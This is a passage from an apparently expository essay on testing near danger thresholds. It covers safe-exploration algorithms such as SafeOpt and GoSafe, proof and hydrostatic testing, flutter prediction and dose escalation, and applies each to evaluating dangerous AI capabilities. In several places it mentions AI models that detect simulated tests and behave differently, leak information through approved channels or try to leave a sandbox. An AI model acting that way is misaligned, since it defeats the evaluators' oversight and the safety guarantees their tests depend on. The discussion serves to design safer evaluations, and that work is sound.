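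Hazard from testing would strengthen the case for pausing early, because late pauses concentrate the hardest testing on the strongest system, where an accident would presumably do the most damage. In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117, so it would still be worthwhile if that month's testing added less than that. This limit is about 50 times the hazard of just running the initial system. By month 16, a pause would not be worthwhile if testing added any hazard.

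These limits depend heavily on the 75% estimate of full-speed risk. Someone who puts this risk at 10% but otherwise agrees with Gan would value the first month of pause at only about 0.009. They should therefore reject a month of testing with a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, while someone who believes the 75% estimate should accept it.

Adding a test hazard to Bova and colleagues' model gives a simple rule for how sensitive tests should be. Suppose that tests with sensitivity *r* miss an average of 1/*r* units of danger, that each missed unit causes an expected harm of *D*, and that each unit of sensitivity adds an expected harm of *c* from the testing itself. The total expected harm is *D*/*r* + *cr*, which is smallest when *r* = √(*D*/*c*). If testing becomes four times as hazardous, the best sensitivity falls by half, and AI systems on average go twice as far past a threshold before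 anyone notices.

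## Algorithms that explore without leaving the region known to be safe

In the threshold models, a reliable warning shortly before the danger made exploration much safer. Some engineering problems have such a warning, because the safety margin shrinks gradually and each test measures how much of it is left. For these problems, computer scientists have designed algorithms that explore step by step, and have proved that with high probability the algorithms never cross the limit. The proofs rely on assumptions that may not hold for AI systems.

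### Choosing the most informative test

In optimal experiment design, statisticians work out in advance how much each possible test would reduce uncertainty, then run the one that would reduce it most.

Suppose an engineer knows that some quantity changes in a straight line as a dial turns from 0 to 10, and wants to estimate the slope from ten noisy measurements. The variance of the estimate is σ²/Σ(*x* − *x̄*)², where σ is the size of the noise, the *x* are the dial settings and *x̄* is their average. The variance is smallest with five measurements at 0 and five at 10. Spreading them evenly from 0 to 10 makes it about two and a half times as large.

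Extreme settings are also where machines break, which is a problem for Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a system's best setting in a few expensive tests. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, point out that the method's most informative tests usually lie far from the starting setting, so it often tries unstable settings early on. A standard version would have begun tuning their drone with a setting that makes it unstable. An evaluator who cared only about information would probably test an AI system in a similar way, starting with the strongest model, no safeguards and real targets.

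The natural fix is to pick the most informative test among the safe ones. Schreiter et al. (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, did this for the task of holding up an inverted pendulum. Their algorithm uses a statistical model to separate safe settings from unsafe ones, then looks among the safe settings for the most uncertain results. They prove an upper bound on its probability of failure.

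### Predicting what an untested setting will do

An algorithm can classify an untested setting as safe only if it can predict the result and estimate how wrong the prediction might be. Most algorithms in this field use a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown curve from a few measurements. It treats the height of the curve at each point as a random quantity and assumes that points close together tend to have similar heights. For each point it gives a best guess and a standard deviation, which is small near a measurement and grows with distance from it.

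The user has to specify how quickly the similarity fades, using a function called the kernel, whose most important number is the length scale. In the kernel that Berkenkamp and colleagues used, the correlation between two points *r* length scales apart is (1 + √3*r*)e^(−√3*r*). This equals 0.78 at half a length scale, 0.48 at one and 0.14 at two.

Suppose the curve is a safety margin, which must stay above 0. Before any measurement, the best guess is 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. An exact measurement at the starting setting gives a margin of 2. At a point whose correlation with the start is ρ, the best guess becomes 2ρ and the standard deviation becomes √(1 − ρ²). A cautious user might call a point safe if the best guess minus two standard deviations is at least 0, which requires ρ to be at least 0.71. The safe region therefore reaches about 0.62 length scales in each direction.

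If the user had assumed a length scale twice as long, the same single measurement would have given a safe region twice as wide. How far an algorithm can explore therefore depends on both the data and how smooth the user assumes the measured function to be.

### How SafeOpt chooses its tests

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt. They had in mind problems such as medical treatment, where someone wants to find the best setting but every setting tried along the way must be acceptable to the patient. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to handle several safety limits that are separate from performance. With one limit, the extended version works as follows:

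1. The user supplies at least one setting that is already known to be safe. This is the first safe set.
2. The algorithm tests a setting and updates its Gaussian process. It then calculates a lower and an upper bound on both the safety margin and the performance at every setting.
3. It enlarges the safe set. Let *l*(*a*) be the lower bound on the margin at a safe setting *a*, and let *L* be the fastest rate at which the margin can change. Any setting *a*′ for which *l*(*a*) − *L*|*a* − *a*′| ≥ 0 must be safe, so the algorithm adds it.
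4. It looks for expanders. These are safe settings where a result as good as the upper bound would let it add at least one new setting to the safe set.
5. It looks for maximisers, which are safe settings that might still turn out to perform best. Their upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
6. It tests the expander or maximiser with the widest gap between its bounds, and goes back to step 2.

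At first the algorithm mostly expands the safe set, because the most uncertain settings usually lie at its edge. Later it alternates between expanding the set and refining its estimate of the best setting.

If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ every test in the whole sequence is safe. The algorithm also finds, after a finite number of tests, a setting almost as good as the best one it could safely reach. The user chooses δ, and the bounds in step 2 widen to match. They lie this many standard deviations on either side of the best guess:

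*B* + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here σ is the size of the measurement noise, γ is the most information the tests so far could have given about the curve, and *B* is the limit on how irregular the curve can be for the chosen kernel.

Making δ very small widens the bounds surprisingly little. With σ = 0.1, γ = 10 and *B* = 2, for example, the bounds are 3.50 standard deviations wide on each side for a δ of 5%, and 3.99 for a δ of one in a million. The difference is small because δ covers only bad luck with the noise. The proof treats the curve as fixed, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an adversary could even choose it, as long as it satisfies the bound *B*. But δ doesn't include the chance that *B*, *L* or the kernel is wrong, so a developer who relied on such a proof to report that a test plan was "safe with probability 99.9%" would be leaving out what is probably the larger part of the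 risk.

### Mapping the safe region first

A company testing an AI system for danger usually cares more about how far the safe region extends than about the best setting. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which separates the two problems. It tests only expanders until the remaining uncertainty about them falls below a tolerance, then looks for the best setting inside the region it has mapped. This avoids comparing uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about performance, which may be on quite different scales. In simulations with 30 random pairs of curves, StageOpt expanded the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good settings sooner.

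Both algorithms test where they are most uncertain. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) argue that this is only a rough proxy for what the user wants to know, which is whether the settings outside the safe set are safe. Their algorithm considers pairs of settings, one inside the safe set and one outside, and runs the inside test that would give the most information about whether the outside setting is safe. This matters when some measurements are noisier than others, because a very noisy test can give little information even where uncertainty is high.

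Their version also works without the slope bound *L* and defines the safe set from the Gaussian process alone. It still needs a kernel and the limit *B*, so the user has to assume something about how quickly the curve can change.

AI evaluators can also choose a harmless test for what it reveals about a dangerous one, without using any of the mathematics. An evaluator might learn more about whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by separately testing the one step that earlier models always failed than by repeating a complete test run just because its score is hard to predict.

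### A worked example with a slope bound

Suppose the safety margin at setting *x* is 3 − 0.6*x*, so the limit is *x* = 5. The user doesn't know this, but knows that 0 is safe and assumes that the margin never falls faster than 1 per unit of *x*. Suppose also that tests measure the margin exactly and that the user always tests at the edge of the safe set.

| Test | Setting | Measured margin | Certified safe up to |
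|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.48 | 4.68 |
| 4 | 4.68 | 0.19 | 4.87 |

Each test covers 60% of the remaining distance to 5, because the true slope is 60% of the assumed maximum. With enough tests, the certified region gets as close to 5 as the user likes without ever passing it. The steps shrink automatically as the margin does, which was not possible with the stopping rule for a hidden threshold.

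Assuming a higher maximum slope is more cautious but requires more tests. If the user assumes a maximum slope of 2 instead of 1, each test covers only 30% of the remaining distance, and reaching 4.87 takes eleven tests instead of four. If the user assumes a maximum slope of 0.5, which is too low, the algorithm treats everything up to 6 as safe after the first test, and the next test may cross the limit.

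Suppose instead that the margin follows the same line up to *x* = 4 and then falls at 5 per unit, which puts the limit at 4.12. The tests at 0 and 3 give the same results as before, so the algorithm again certifies 4.2, where the margin is −0.4. The user could not have foreseen this from the data, because both tests lie on the gentle part of the curve.

Taking smaller steps doesn't fix this. A user who goes only half of the certified distance each time tests 0, 1.5, 2.55, 3.29 and 3.80 without trouble, then crosses the limit at 4.16. Assuming the correct maximum slope of 5 does fix it, but the user then needs twelve tests to certify a range of 3.92, whereas two tests certified 4.2 under the wrong assumption. To allow for a cliff, an algorithm has to assume everywhere on the curve that the cliff might start at the next step.

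### Drones, a pendulum and a patient

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot, a small commercial four-rotor drone. The drone had to move one metre, and SafeOpt tuned two numbers in the drone's control program. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. Starting from a poor but stable setting, it ran 30 experiments. None fell below the safety limit, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly.

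By the rule of three, 30 flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10% per flight. The experiment also didn't use the formula from the proof. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the bounds at two standard deviations, because they consider that the proven width may be impractically cautious, and they dropped the slope bound. They explain in the 2016 paper that a constant width roughly limits the chance of failure in each test, not over the whole sequence. If every flight had been exactly at the edge of the safe set, with an independent 2.3% chance of failure, there would have been a 50% chance of at least one failure in 30 flights. Most of the flights were presumably well inside the safe set.

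In a later experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues gave the drone a more sophisticated controller and again defined safety by performance alone, this time measured by how closely the drone followed its target. The algorithm moved towards increasingly aggressive settings, which track the target well in theory but amplify sensor errors, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, and the algorithm kept within it.

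The proof covers only the quantities that the user thought to limit. In an AI test, a limit on attempts to reach outside computers would not stop a model from leaking information through an approved channel.

Another experiment in the same paper most resembles scaling. The drone flew in a circle of radius 1 metre at 1 metre per second. The researchers then raised the speed, using what the algorithm had learned at lower speeds to predict which settings would be safe at higher ones. The limit on tracking error stopped them at 1.8 metres per second. The best settings changed as the speed rose, because the aggressive ones that worked at low speed were unsafe at high speed.

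In the longest experiment, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues used StageOpt to choose patterns of electrical stimulation for the spinal cord of one patient with paralysis in all four limbs, who was trying to regain a grip. Over 10 weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had mapped the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 it was finding better patterns than their own best choice. In industry, *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) tested a faster version of SafeOpt on a precision positioning machine, which tracked its target 30% better than it did with another safe-learning algorithm.

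In these experiments, a safety violation would have broken a machine or delivered a painful stimulus, so the researchers could choose their smoothness assumptions by judgment and accept occasional mistakes.

### Where the guarantee runs out

SafeOpt needs a safe setting to begin. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process with the usual uninformative starting guess can't identify any setting as safe with high probability. In robotics, an engineer can often supply a safe setting from a simulation or from experience. That setting must also perform better than the safety limit requires. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause note that if the limit equals the performance of the starting controller, the algorithm can't certify any neighbouring settings as safe and so never explores.

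A second limitation is that SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe region to reach another safe one, even if the settings there are much better. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by monitoring each experiment as it runs. The algorithm first learns which states the machine can still recover from, and which backup controller to use in each. It then tries settings not known to be safe, and switches to the backup when the machine nears the edge of the recoverable states.

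In experiments with a pendulum that a motorised arm has to keep upright, GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pendulum never fell. In two runs, an algorithm that permits failures found a similar controller much faster than GoSafe, in 28 and 18 tests, but the pendulum fell 10 and 7 times.

GoSafe is a good model for live monitoring of AI tests. An evaluator who can detect danger early enough to stop the run can safely try things that would otherwise be too risky. The method depends on measuring the machine's state often enough and on the backup still working when it takes over. If a monitor detects an AI agent sending out a file, stopping the agent won't get the file back.

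The most serious limitation is that the assumption about smoothness may be wrong. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that the wrong slope bound can make the algorithm either too conservative or unsafe, and Zagorowska and colleagues say that the need to know this bound limited SafeOpt's practical use. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that estimating smoothness from the data as they arrive is known to work badly when the algorithm chooses the data, and that the resulting bounds may not contain the true curve. They therefore fix the kernel before the first experiment, based on what they already know about the machine.

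### When actions have lasting effects

SafeOpt treats every test as a fresh start. The drone returns to its starting position, and the last setting doesn't affect the next test. But when a learning agent moves through the world, each action changes what it can do next. Moldovan and Abbeel worked on this problem in 2012, and Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause did in 2016. Bottero and colleagues describe the 2016 method as exploring with essentially the same ideas as SafeOpt.

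The agent must also be able to get back from the places it explores. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues summarise the usual approach as restricting the agent to behavior that, with high probability, lets it recover from any state it visits. Suppose a rover can drive down slopes of up to 30 degrees but can only climb slopes of up to 20. It could drive into a crater with 25-degree sides but could not drive out. A safe-exploration algorithm must therefore exclude the crater, even though nothing in it would damage the rover.

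Evaluators can therefore ask of any AI test whether they could restore everything to the way it was before. If a model runs in a sealed sandbox with fixed weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), they can wipe the sandbox and start again, and SafeOpt's assumption that tests are independent roughly holds. If they train the model further, they can still go back to the earlier copy, provided the trained version doesn't leak. If the model can send messages to strangers, they can't undo the test, and its safety depends on everything that might follow from it.

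### Agents that must try everything

Any of these algorithms may never find the best option. SafeOpt, for example, is guaranteed to find only the best setting that it can reach safely. A stronger goal is an asymptotically optimal agent, which eventually behaves as well as possible whatever the world is like.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. So, sooner or later, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. Because the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, in which case they call it incapacitated.

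To see why the lemma holds, suppose an agent has never opened a certain door. Some possible world matches everything the agent has seen so far and has the best reward behind that door. An agent guaranteed to do well in every world must do well in that one, so it must eventually open the door, even if the door actually leads to a trap, because it can't tell the two worlds apart without opening it.

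The guarantee doesn't protect the agent from the trap either. Long-run optimality means doing as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent at the bottom of a pit can still satisfy it.

The theorem says that such an agent must either fall into each trap or lose access to it, which is a little weaker than the summary sometimes given, that it must fall into every trap. The theorem also assumes that the agent is not in a world where it can count on near-perfect rewards forever, since it would then have no reason to keep exploring. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that their results apply to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. Such agents exist, at least as mathematical objects. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one, called Inq, that becomes optimal in every computable world, provided it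 plans only a limited distance ahead. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more.

The theorem implies that a testing programme guaranteed to discover everything a system could do, with no prior knowledge of what is dangerous, would eventually trigger every harm it can trigger. SafeOpt avoids this by assuming a smoothness that rules out most of the worlds in which an untried action would be disastrous, and by not exploring beyond the region it can certify as safe.

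The theorem applies less directly to evaluators than to agents that learn on their own indefinitely. Evaluators can stop testing, can often reset the system, and know quite a lot about which actions are dangerous. But the theorem does mean that a developer who wants complete knowledge of a model's abilities with no risk from testing has to get some of that knowledge another way, such as through interpretability research.

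### What an AI version would need

To use SafeOpt on an AI system, a developer would need a parameter to vary, a safe starting value, a safety margin it can measure, and a bound on how fast that margin can fall as the parameter changes.

The algorithm could plausibly take small steps along axes such as the length of a run, the number of computers an agent can reach, and the amount of extra training used for elicitation. For scaling, the axis could be the computing power used in training. But some of the most important choices aren't on an axis. Internet access is either on or off, and so, mostly, are a model's refusals. The algorithm can't take a small step between the two unless evaluators create intermediate settings, for example by allowing access to ten approved websites, then a hundred. Berkenkamp and colleagues also say that their method suits problems with only a few dimensions, while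 an AI system has many skills that could become dangerous.

The safe start is the easiest to find. A developer can begin with an older model, or with short runs in a sealed sandbox, that have done no harm so far. That record is weaker evidence of safety if harm takes a long time to appear. Relying on it also assumes that what was safe stays safe. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues likewise assume that their patient's condition and response to stimulation stay constant, and they list changing conditions as a problem for future work.

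The margin is harder to establish because SafeOpt needs a lower bound on the distance to the limit, and tests of dangerous abilities give only an upper bound. The algorithm can handle noise that is as likely to push a measurement up as down, but not an error that always goes in the dangerous direction. If every test in the worked example overstated the margin by 0.5, the algorithm would certify 3.5, then 4.9 and then 5.46 as safe, and the last is past the limit at 5.

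The slope bound is the weakest point. For a drone, engineers can base it on physics and experience with similar machines. Doctors who raise the dose of a new drug step by step need the same kind of assumption, which they can base on other drugs. Nobody has a comparable basis for saying how much more dangerous an AI model can become when its training doubles in size or it gets better tools. The cliff in the worked example shows that past measurements can't supply the bound, although experiments on whether abilities jump suddenly in larger models are relevant. The threshold models are in effect the extreme case, in which there is no sign of how much margin remains until none is left.

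The developer can still estimate how much this matters. Suppose it sets δ at 0.1% and thinks there is a 5% chance that its slope bound is too low, in which case it would cross the danger threshold half the time. The total risk is about 2.6%, nearly all of it from the slope bound. If the loss were 1,000 times the gain, the risk would have to be below 0.1%. Even with a δ of zero, the developer would have to be at least 99.8% sure of its slope bound, which seems out of reach for now.

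These algorithms look more useful for limiting smaller, recoverable harms during tests. The developer could set the limit well short of the real danger, for example at a certain rate of blocked attempts to leave the sandbox, and put a second barrier outside the sandbox. In the worked example with the cliff, suppose that real harm begins only when the margin reaches −1. The test at 4.2 then crosses the limit but does no harm. It also shows that the margin fell by 1.6 over a distance of 1.2, which is faster than the assumed maximum, so the user learns that the assumption was wrong and can stop.

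This works only if the cliff isn't too steep for the buffer. A step of size *d* from a point with margin *m* ends no lower than *m* − *Kd*, where *K* is the true maximum slope, so a buffer of *b* is enough if *d* is at most (*m* + *b*)/*K*. For the step from 3 to 4.2, a buffer of 1 would protect against any slope up to about 1.8 along the whole step. The cliff in the example was much steeper, and the user escaped harm only because the cliff started late in the step. So the developer still needs a rough estimate of *K*, and a buffer only allows that estimate to be wrong by a larger factor.

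## Engineering and medical tests that must not reach the failure point

Engineers and doctors tested close to the point of failure long before safe-exploration algorithms existed. Their methods differ mainly in what the tester is willing to damage.

In a destructive test, engineers break some samples to estimate how strong the others are. In a proof test, they load the item that will go into service with more than it should ever have to carry in use, and keep it if it survives.

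Suppose a factory makes steel links whose strength follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and each link must carry a load of 75 in service. About 0.62% of the links are too weak. An engineer who doesn't know this could break 30 links and fit a bell curve to the results. Even if the sample's mean and standard deviation exactly matched the true values, a 95% confidence interval for the share of weak links would run from about 0.06% to 3.8%.

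The weakest of the 30 links would typically hold about 80, so this estimate also assumes that the bell curve holds for strengths the engineer has never seen. Without that assumption, the engineer would have to break about 480 links and find none weaker than 75 to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.62% are too weak. Even then, the engineer wouldn't know which of the remaining links are too weak.

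### What a proof test costs

If the engineer loads every link to 85, 6.7% of them will break, and no surviving link will fail at 75 as long as its strength doesn't change. The test prevents failures in 0.62% of links in service by breaking 6.7% on the test bench, so it is worthwhile only if a failure in service is more than about 11 times as harmful as one on the bench. A crane easily meets this condition, because a link that breaks in service may kill someone. If the two failures were equally harmful, the test would do about 11 times as much harm as it prevented.

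About nine in ten of the links that break in the test were strong enough for service. A proof load of 75 would have broken only the weak ones but left no margin for strength the links lose later. The table shows how the answer changes if the links lose strength in service or if the test itself weakens them.

| What happens to the links | Service failures without the test | Links broken by the test | Service failures after the test | How much cheaper a test failure must be |
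|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength never changes | 0.62% | 6.7% | None | 11 times |
| Each link loses 8 units of strength in service | 4.5% | 6.7% | None | 1.5 times |
| The test takes 12 units from each survivor | 0.62% | 6.7% | 3.0% | The test never pays |

In the last case, links that started with a strength between 85 and 87 survive the test but are left too weak for service. The test breaks one link in fifteen and makes service failures about five times as common.

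### How survival limits the size of a crack

*Significant Issues in Proof Testing*, a review for NASA by Chell, McClung and colleagues (1994), says that before 1959 engineers used proof tests to expose bad material and workmanship but could not quantify what a successful test meant for later use. Fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks grow and break things, gave them a way to do this.

In a brittle material, a crack of depth *a* runs through the part when *Yσ*√(π*a*) reaches *K*. Here *σ* is the stress, *Y* is a number that depends on the crack's shape, and *K* is the material's toughness. The largest crack that a part can survive is therefore

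*a* = (*K*/*Yσ*)² / π.

If a part survives the proof load, it can't contain a crack larger than this formula gives for that load, because a larger one would have broken it. AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method*, part of an online handbook on aircraft structures, explains how Tiffany and Masters used this in 1965 to guarantee a minimum safe life. The engineer assumes the part contains the largest crack that could have survived the test, then calculates how long that crack would take to grow to the size that fails at the service load. The part is safe for at least that long, and a new proof test before then can extend its life. Chell and colleagues report that for the most critical aerospace parts, the calculated life may have to be up to four times the interval before the next test.

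The crack size a part can tolerate falls with the square of the load. With a proof load 1.5 times the service load, the largest crack that could survive the test would have to grow to 2.25 times its size before the part failed in service. With the loads of 85 and 75 from the example, it would have to grow by only 28%. Testing in the cold can increase the margin, because some metals are less tough at low temperatures. If cooling cut toughness by a fifth, the 2.25 would rise to about 3.5, though more parts would break in the test.

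When working out what a proof test has ruled out, the engineer should assume the highest plausible toughness, because a tougher part can survive the test with a larger crack. For service, the engineer should make the usual safe assumption of the lowest plausible toughness, in case the crack grows into poorer metal. If toughness can be 10% above or below average, the margin shrinks by a third. With a proof factor of 1.5, the largest crack that could survive the test would still have to grow by half before the part failed in service. But the test at 85 no longer guarantees any safe service, because a crack that survived it could be large enough to fail immediately at 75.

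Chell and colleagues prefer calculating probabilities to combining worst-case assumptions. They warn that proof tests are poor at finding flaws in ductile metals, which tear slowly and can survive with large cracks. The engine maker Rocketdyne found that loading its parts several times improved their survival in service, even though each load extends the cracks. Chell and colleagues think only a probabilistic analysis can explain this, by showing that removing the bad parts improves survival more than damage to the remaining parts reduces it.

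### When the test does the damage

A proof test can lengthen existing cracks or start new ones, though it can also help, for example by blunting the tip of a crack. Chell and colleagues therefore argue that surviving the test is not enough to show that a part is fit for service unless someone has also estimated the damage the test did.

Pipeline operators have long records of this trade-off because they repeatedly test some pipelines by filling them with water at high pressure. Kolovich and Kiefner (2013), in *Effectiveness of Hydrostatic Testing for Assessing the Integrity of ERW and Flash-weld*, studied six cases covering 2,096 miles of pipeline. They describe "pressure reversals", in which a pipe fails at a lower pressure than it has already withstood. Small reversals are common in repeated tests, but Kolovich and Kiefner consider one large enough to cause failure at normal operating pressure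 extremely unlikely. Raising the test pressure further above the operating pressure makes it even less likely.

One pipeline in their study had eight seam splits in service between its 13th and 35th years, including one a month after a test of the same segment. From the 37th year, the operator tested the whole pipeline every four or five years. Four rounds of testing broke 7, 13, 10 and 3 weak seams, and over 15 years the pipeline had one rupture and two pinhole leaks in service. The improvement probably came from testing often enough to catch cracks before they grew to a dangerous size.

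A test can also be too gentle, damaging a part without exposing its defect. In September 2010, a gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, listed among the contributing causes that older pipelines were exempt from pressure testing, which would probably have found the defects. Caligiuri (2015) argues that a test in 1956 most likely started the crack. One section of pipe had its seam welded only on the outside. He calculates that a test at 500 pounds per square inch, 1.25 times the maximum operating pressure, could have torn this weld without bursting the pipe. Ordinary pressure changes would then have lengthened the crack for decades, until the pipe burst at 386 pounds per square inch.

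Caligiuri infers that the 1956 test took place from the standard in force at the time and from the lack of any other plausible cause for the tear. His Exponent profile, *Robert Caligiuri*, lists the pipeline industry among his clients, which is a reason for some caution about his argument that the operator did test the pipe. But he also calculates that the operator's current procedure, at 1.7 times the maximum operating pressure, would have burst the pipe and exposed the missing weld. Whether or not the 1956 test took place, a sufficiently hard test would have prevented the accident. If Caligiuri is right, the 1956 test damaged the pipe but was not hard enough to reveal the damage.

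The length of the test matters too. Oil & Gas Journal's *Study questions specified hydrotest hold time's value* describes four hypothetical cracks, each slightly less severe than the last, in pipes held at the same pressure. The pipes fail after about 10 minutes, 2.5 hours, 5 days and a month. An eight-hour test would break two of them and leave the other two in service with longer cracks than before.

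### Why engineers fill pressure vessels with water

A gas at high pressure stores far more energy than water at the same pressure, because gas compresses easily and water hardly at all. At around 100 times atmospheric pressure, gas stores roughly 200 times as much energy, according to the magazine Chemical Engineering. If a ductile vessel full of water cracks, the pressure collapses once a little water escapes, and the vessel usually just leaks. Gas keeps expanding through the crack and can tear the vessel apart.

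Water and gas at the same pressure push equally hard on a pipe's wall, so engineers learn nearly as much about its strength by testing with water, which is safer. AIGA's *Guideline for Pressure Testing of Field-Installed Piping and Equipment*, from an association of industrial gas companies, recommends water wherever practical, at a proof pressure typically 110% to 150% of the maximum working pressure. Some systems can't tolerate leftover moisture, so engineers test them with gas, usually at a lower pressure. In both cases they raise the pressure in steps and make sure people are behind a barrier or at a safe distance before exceeding the working pressure.

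Some kinds of load have no such substitute. Chell and colleagues mention a turbine disc at Hinkley Point A, a British nuclear power station, which broke up catastrophically when its operators deliberately ran it too fast. A violent failure does more damage and may also destroy the evidence of what caused it, so engineers learn less from it.

AI evaluators make a similar substitution when they replace real targets with simulated ones, but a model may detect the simulation and behave differently. Engineers don't have this problem when they test a steel wall, because it responds only to pressure.

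### Predicting flutter without flying into it

Flutter is a vibration of an aircraft's structure that draws energy from the air flowing past. At low speeds, the air damps the structure's vibrations. Above the flutter speed, each swing is larger than the one before, and a wing can break off within seconds. A pilot therefore can't safely find the flutter speed by reaching it.

To test an aircraft for flutter, engineers shake its wings at a speed they consider safe and measure how fast the vibration dies away. If damping is 5% of the level that would prevent oscillation, each swing is about 73% as large as the one before. At 1%, each swing is about 94% as large, and with no damping the vibration never stops. The engineers repeat the measurement at slightly higher speeds and extrapolate to the speed at which damping would reach zero. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995)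 reviews several decades of methods for shaking the aircraft and analysing the results.

The table shows how this works for two imaginary wings. The prediction comes from a straight line through the last two measurements.

| Speed in knots | Damping of wing A | Damping of wing B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 450 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 500 | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| 550 | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Predicted flutter speed | 700 | About 1,000 |
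| True flutter speed | 700 | 600 |

Engineers get early warning of flutter on wing A. The damping of wing B barely changes and then collapses within 50 knots, so the next test point would destroy the wing. Engineers call this sudden or explosive flutter.

They have a partial remedy because they understand the physics. In a common kind of flutter, the wing's bending and twisting vibrations move towards the same frequency as speed rises, and flutter starts when they merge. If the two vibrations have frequencies *ω*₁ and *ω*₂ and similar light damping, the quantity

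[(*ω*₂² − *ω*₁²)/2]²

falls to about zero at the flutter speed. Engineers call the general version of this quantity the flutter margin. It usually shrinks steadily even when the damping doesn't, so it can give a warning that damping alone would miss. Someone without a theory of flutter would have no reason to watch the frequencies.

Flutter testing is still very dangerous because predictions are often unreliable, according to a NASA Tech Briefs article about a small test wing mounted beneath an F-15B jet. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2003), a separate comparison, recommends relying heavily on flight data for the final prediction at the high-speed test points. So the measurements that determine the flutter speed are also the most dangerous to make.

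Engineers can do some of the dangerous testing on models. Reed (1981), in *Aeroelasticity Matters*, describes wind-tunnel models as a well-established way to study the flutter margins of new designs. A model helps only if it includes whatever causes the flutter. Plane & Pilot's *Fixing Flutter Is Nothing New* describes two crashes of the Lockheed Electra after the airliner had entered service. After the second, in March 1960, engineers tested a one-eighth-scale model in a wind tunnel and found that at certain speeds the engines and propellers could wobble three times a second, matching the wings' flutter frequency. A test of the wing alone would not have shown this.

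### Raising the dose of a new drug

Doctors who give a cancer drug to people for the first time usually want to find the maximum tolerated dose. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* defines this as the dose at which the chance of an unacceptable side effect reaches a target, usually 20% to 33%. Raising the dose too slowly also harms seriously ill patients, because they get doses too small to help them.

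Most trials use the 3+3 rule. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces it to a course in Brussels in 1972 and describes it as follows. Three patients enter the trial one at a time, at least a week apart, and receive the same dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If two or more do, the trial stops. If exactly one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors may go higher only if none of these three has a severe reaction.

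Let *p* be the chance of a severe reaction at the current dose. The probability that the rule moves to a higher dose is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

The rule has a 49% chance (0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343) of moving past a dose that harms 30% of patients. The chance is 91% for a dose that harms 10% of patients and 17% for one that harms half of them.

These errors accumulate over a trial. Suppose five doses harm 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 45% of patients, and the doctors want to find the 20% dose. The rule takes the last dose that patients tolerated as the maximum. It selects the 20% dose in 32% of trials, a lower dose or none in 37%, and a higher dose in 31%. So six patients per dose are too few to locate the limit accurately, even though the rule is very cautious at each step.

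The continual reassessment method uses the results from every dose tried so far to choose the next one. Doctors assume a family of curves for how toxicity rises with dose, update the probability of each curve after every few patients, and give the next patients the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. Escalation with overdose control uses the same curves but limits the probability, often to 25%, that the next dose is above the maximum tolerated dose.

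Suppose the doctors think three curves are equally likely and have just treated three patients at the third dose. The table gives the chance of a severe reaction.

| Dose | If the drug is harsh | If it is as expected | If it is mild | Estimate if one of the three reacts | Estimate if none reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 0.3% | 12% | 4% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 1% | 19% | 7% |
| 3 | 45% | 20% | 4% | 29% | 14% |
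| 4 | 55% | 30% | 9% | 39% | 21% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 20% | 52% | 33% |

With a target of 30%, the continual reassessment method stays at dose 3 after one reaction. After no reactions, it skips dose 4 and goes to dose 5. Doctors often add a rule to prevent such skips. Overdose control goes to dose 4 after no reactions, because there is a 43% chance that dose 5 is too high. After one reaction, it drops to dose 1, because there is a 45% chance that the drug is harsh, in which case doses 2 and 3 are both too high.

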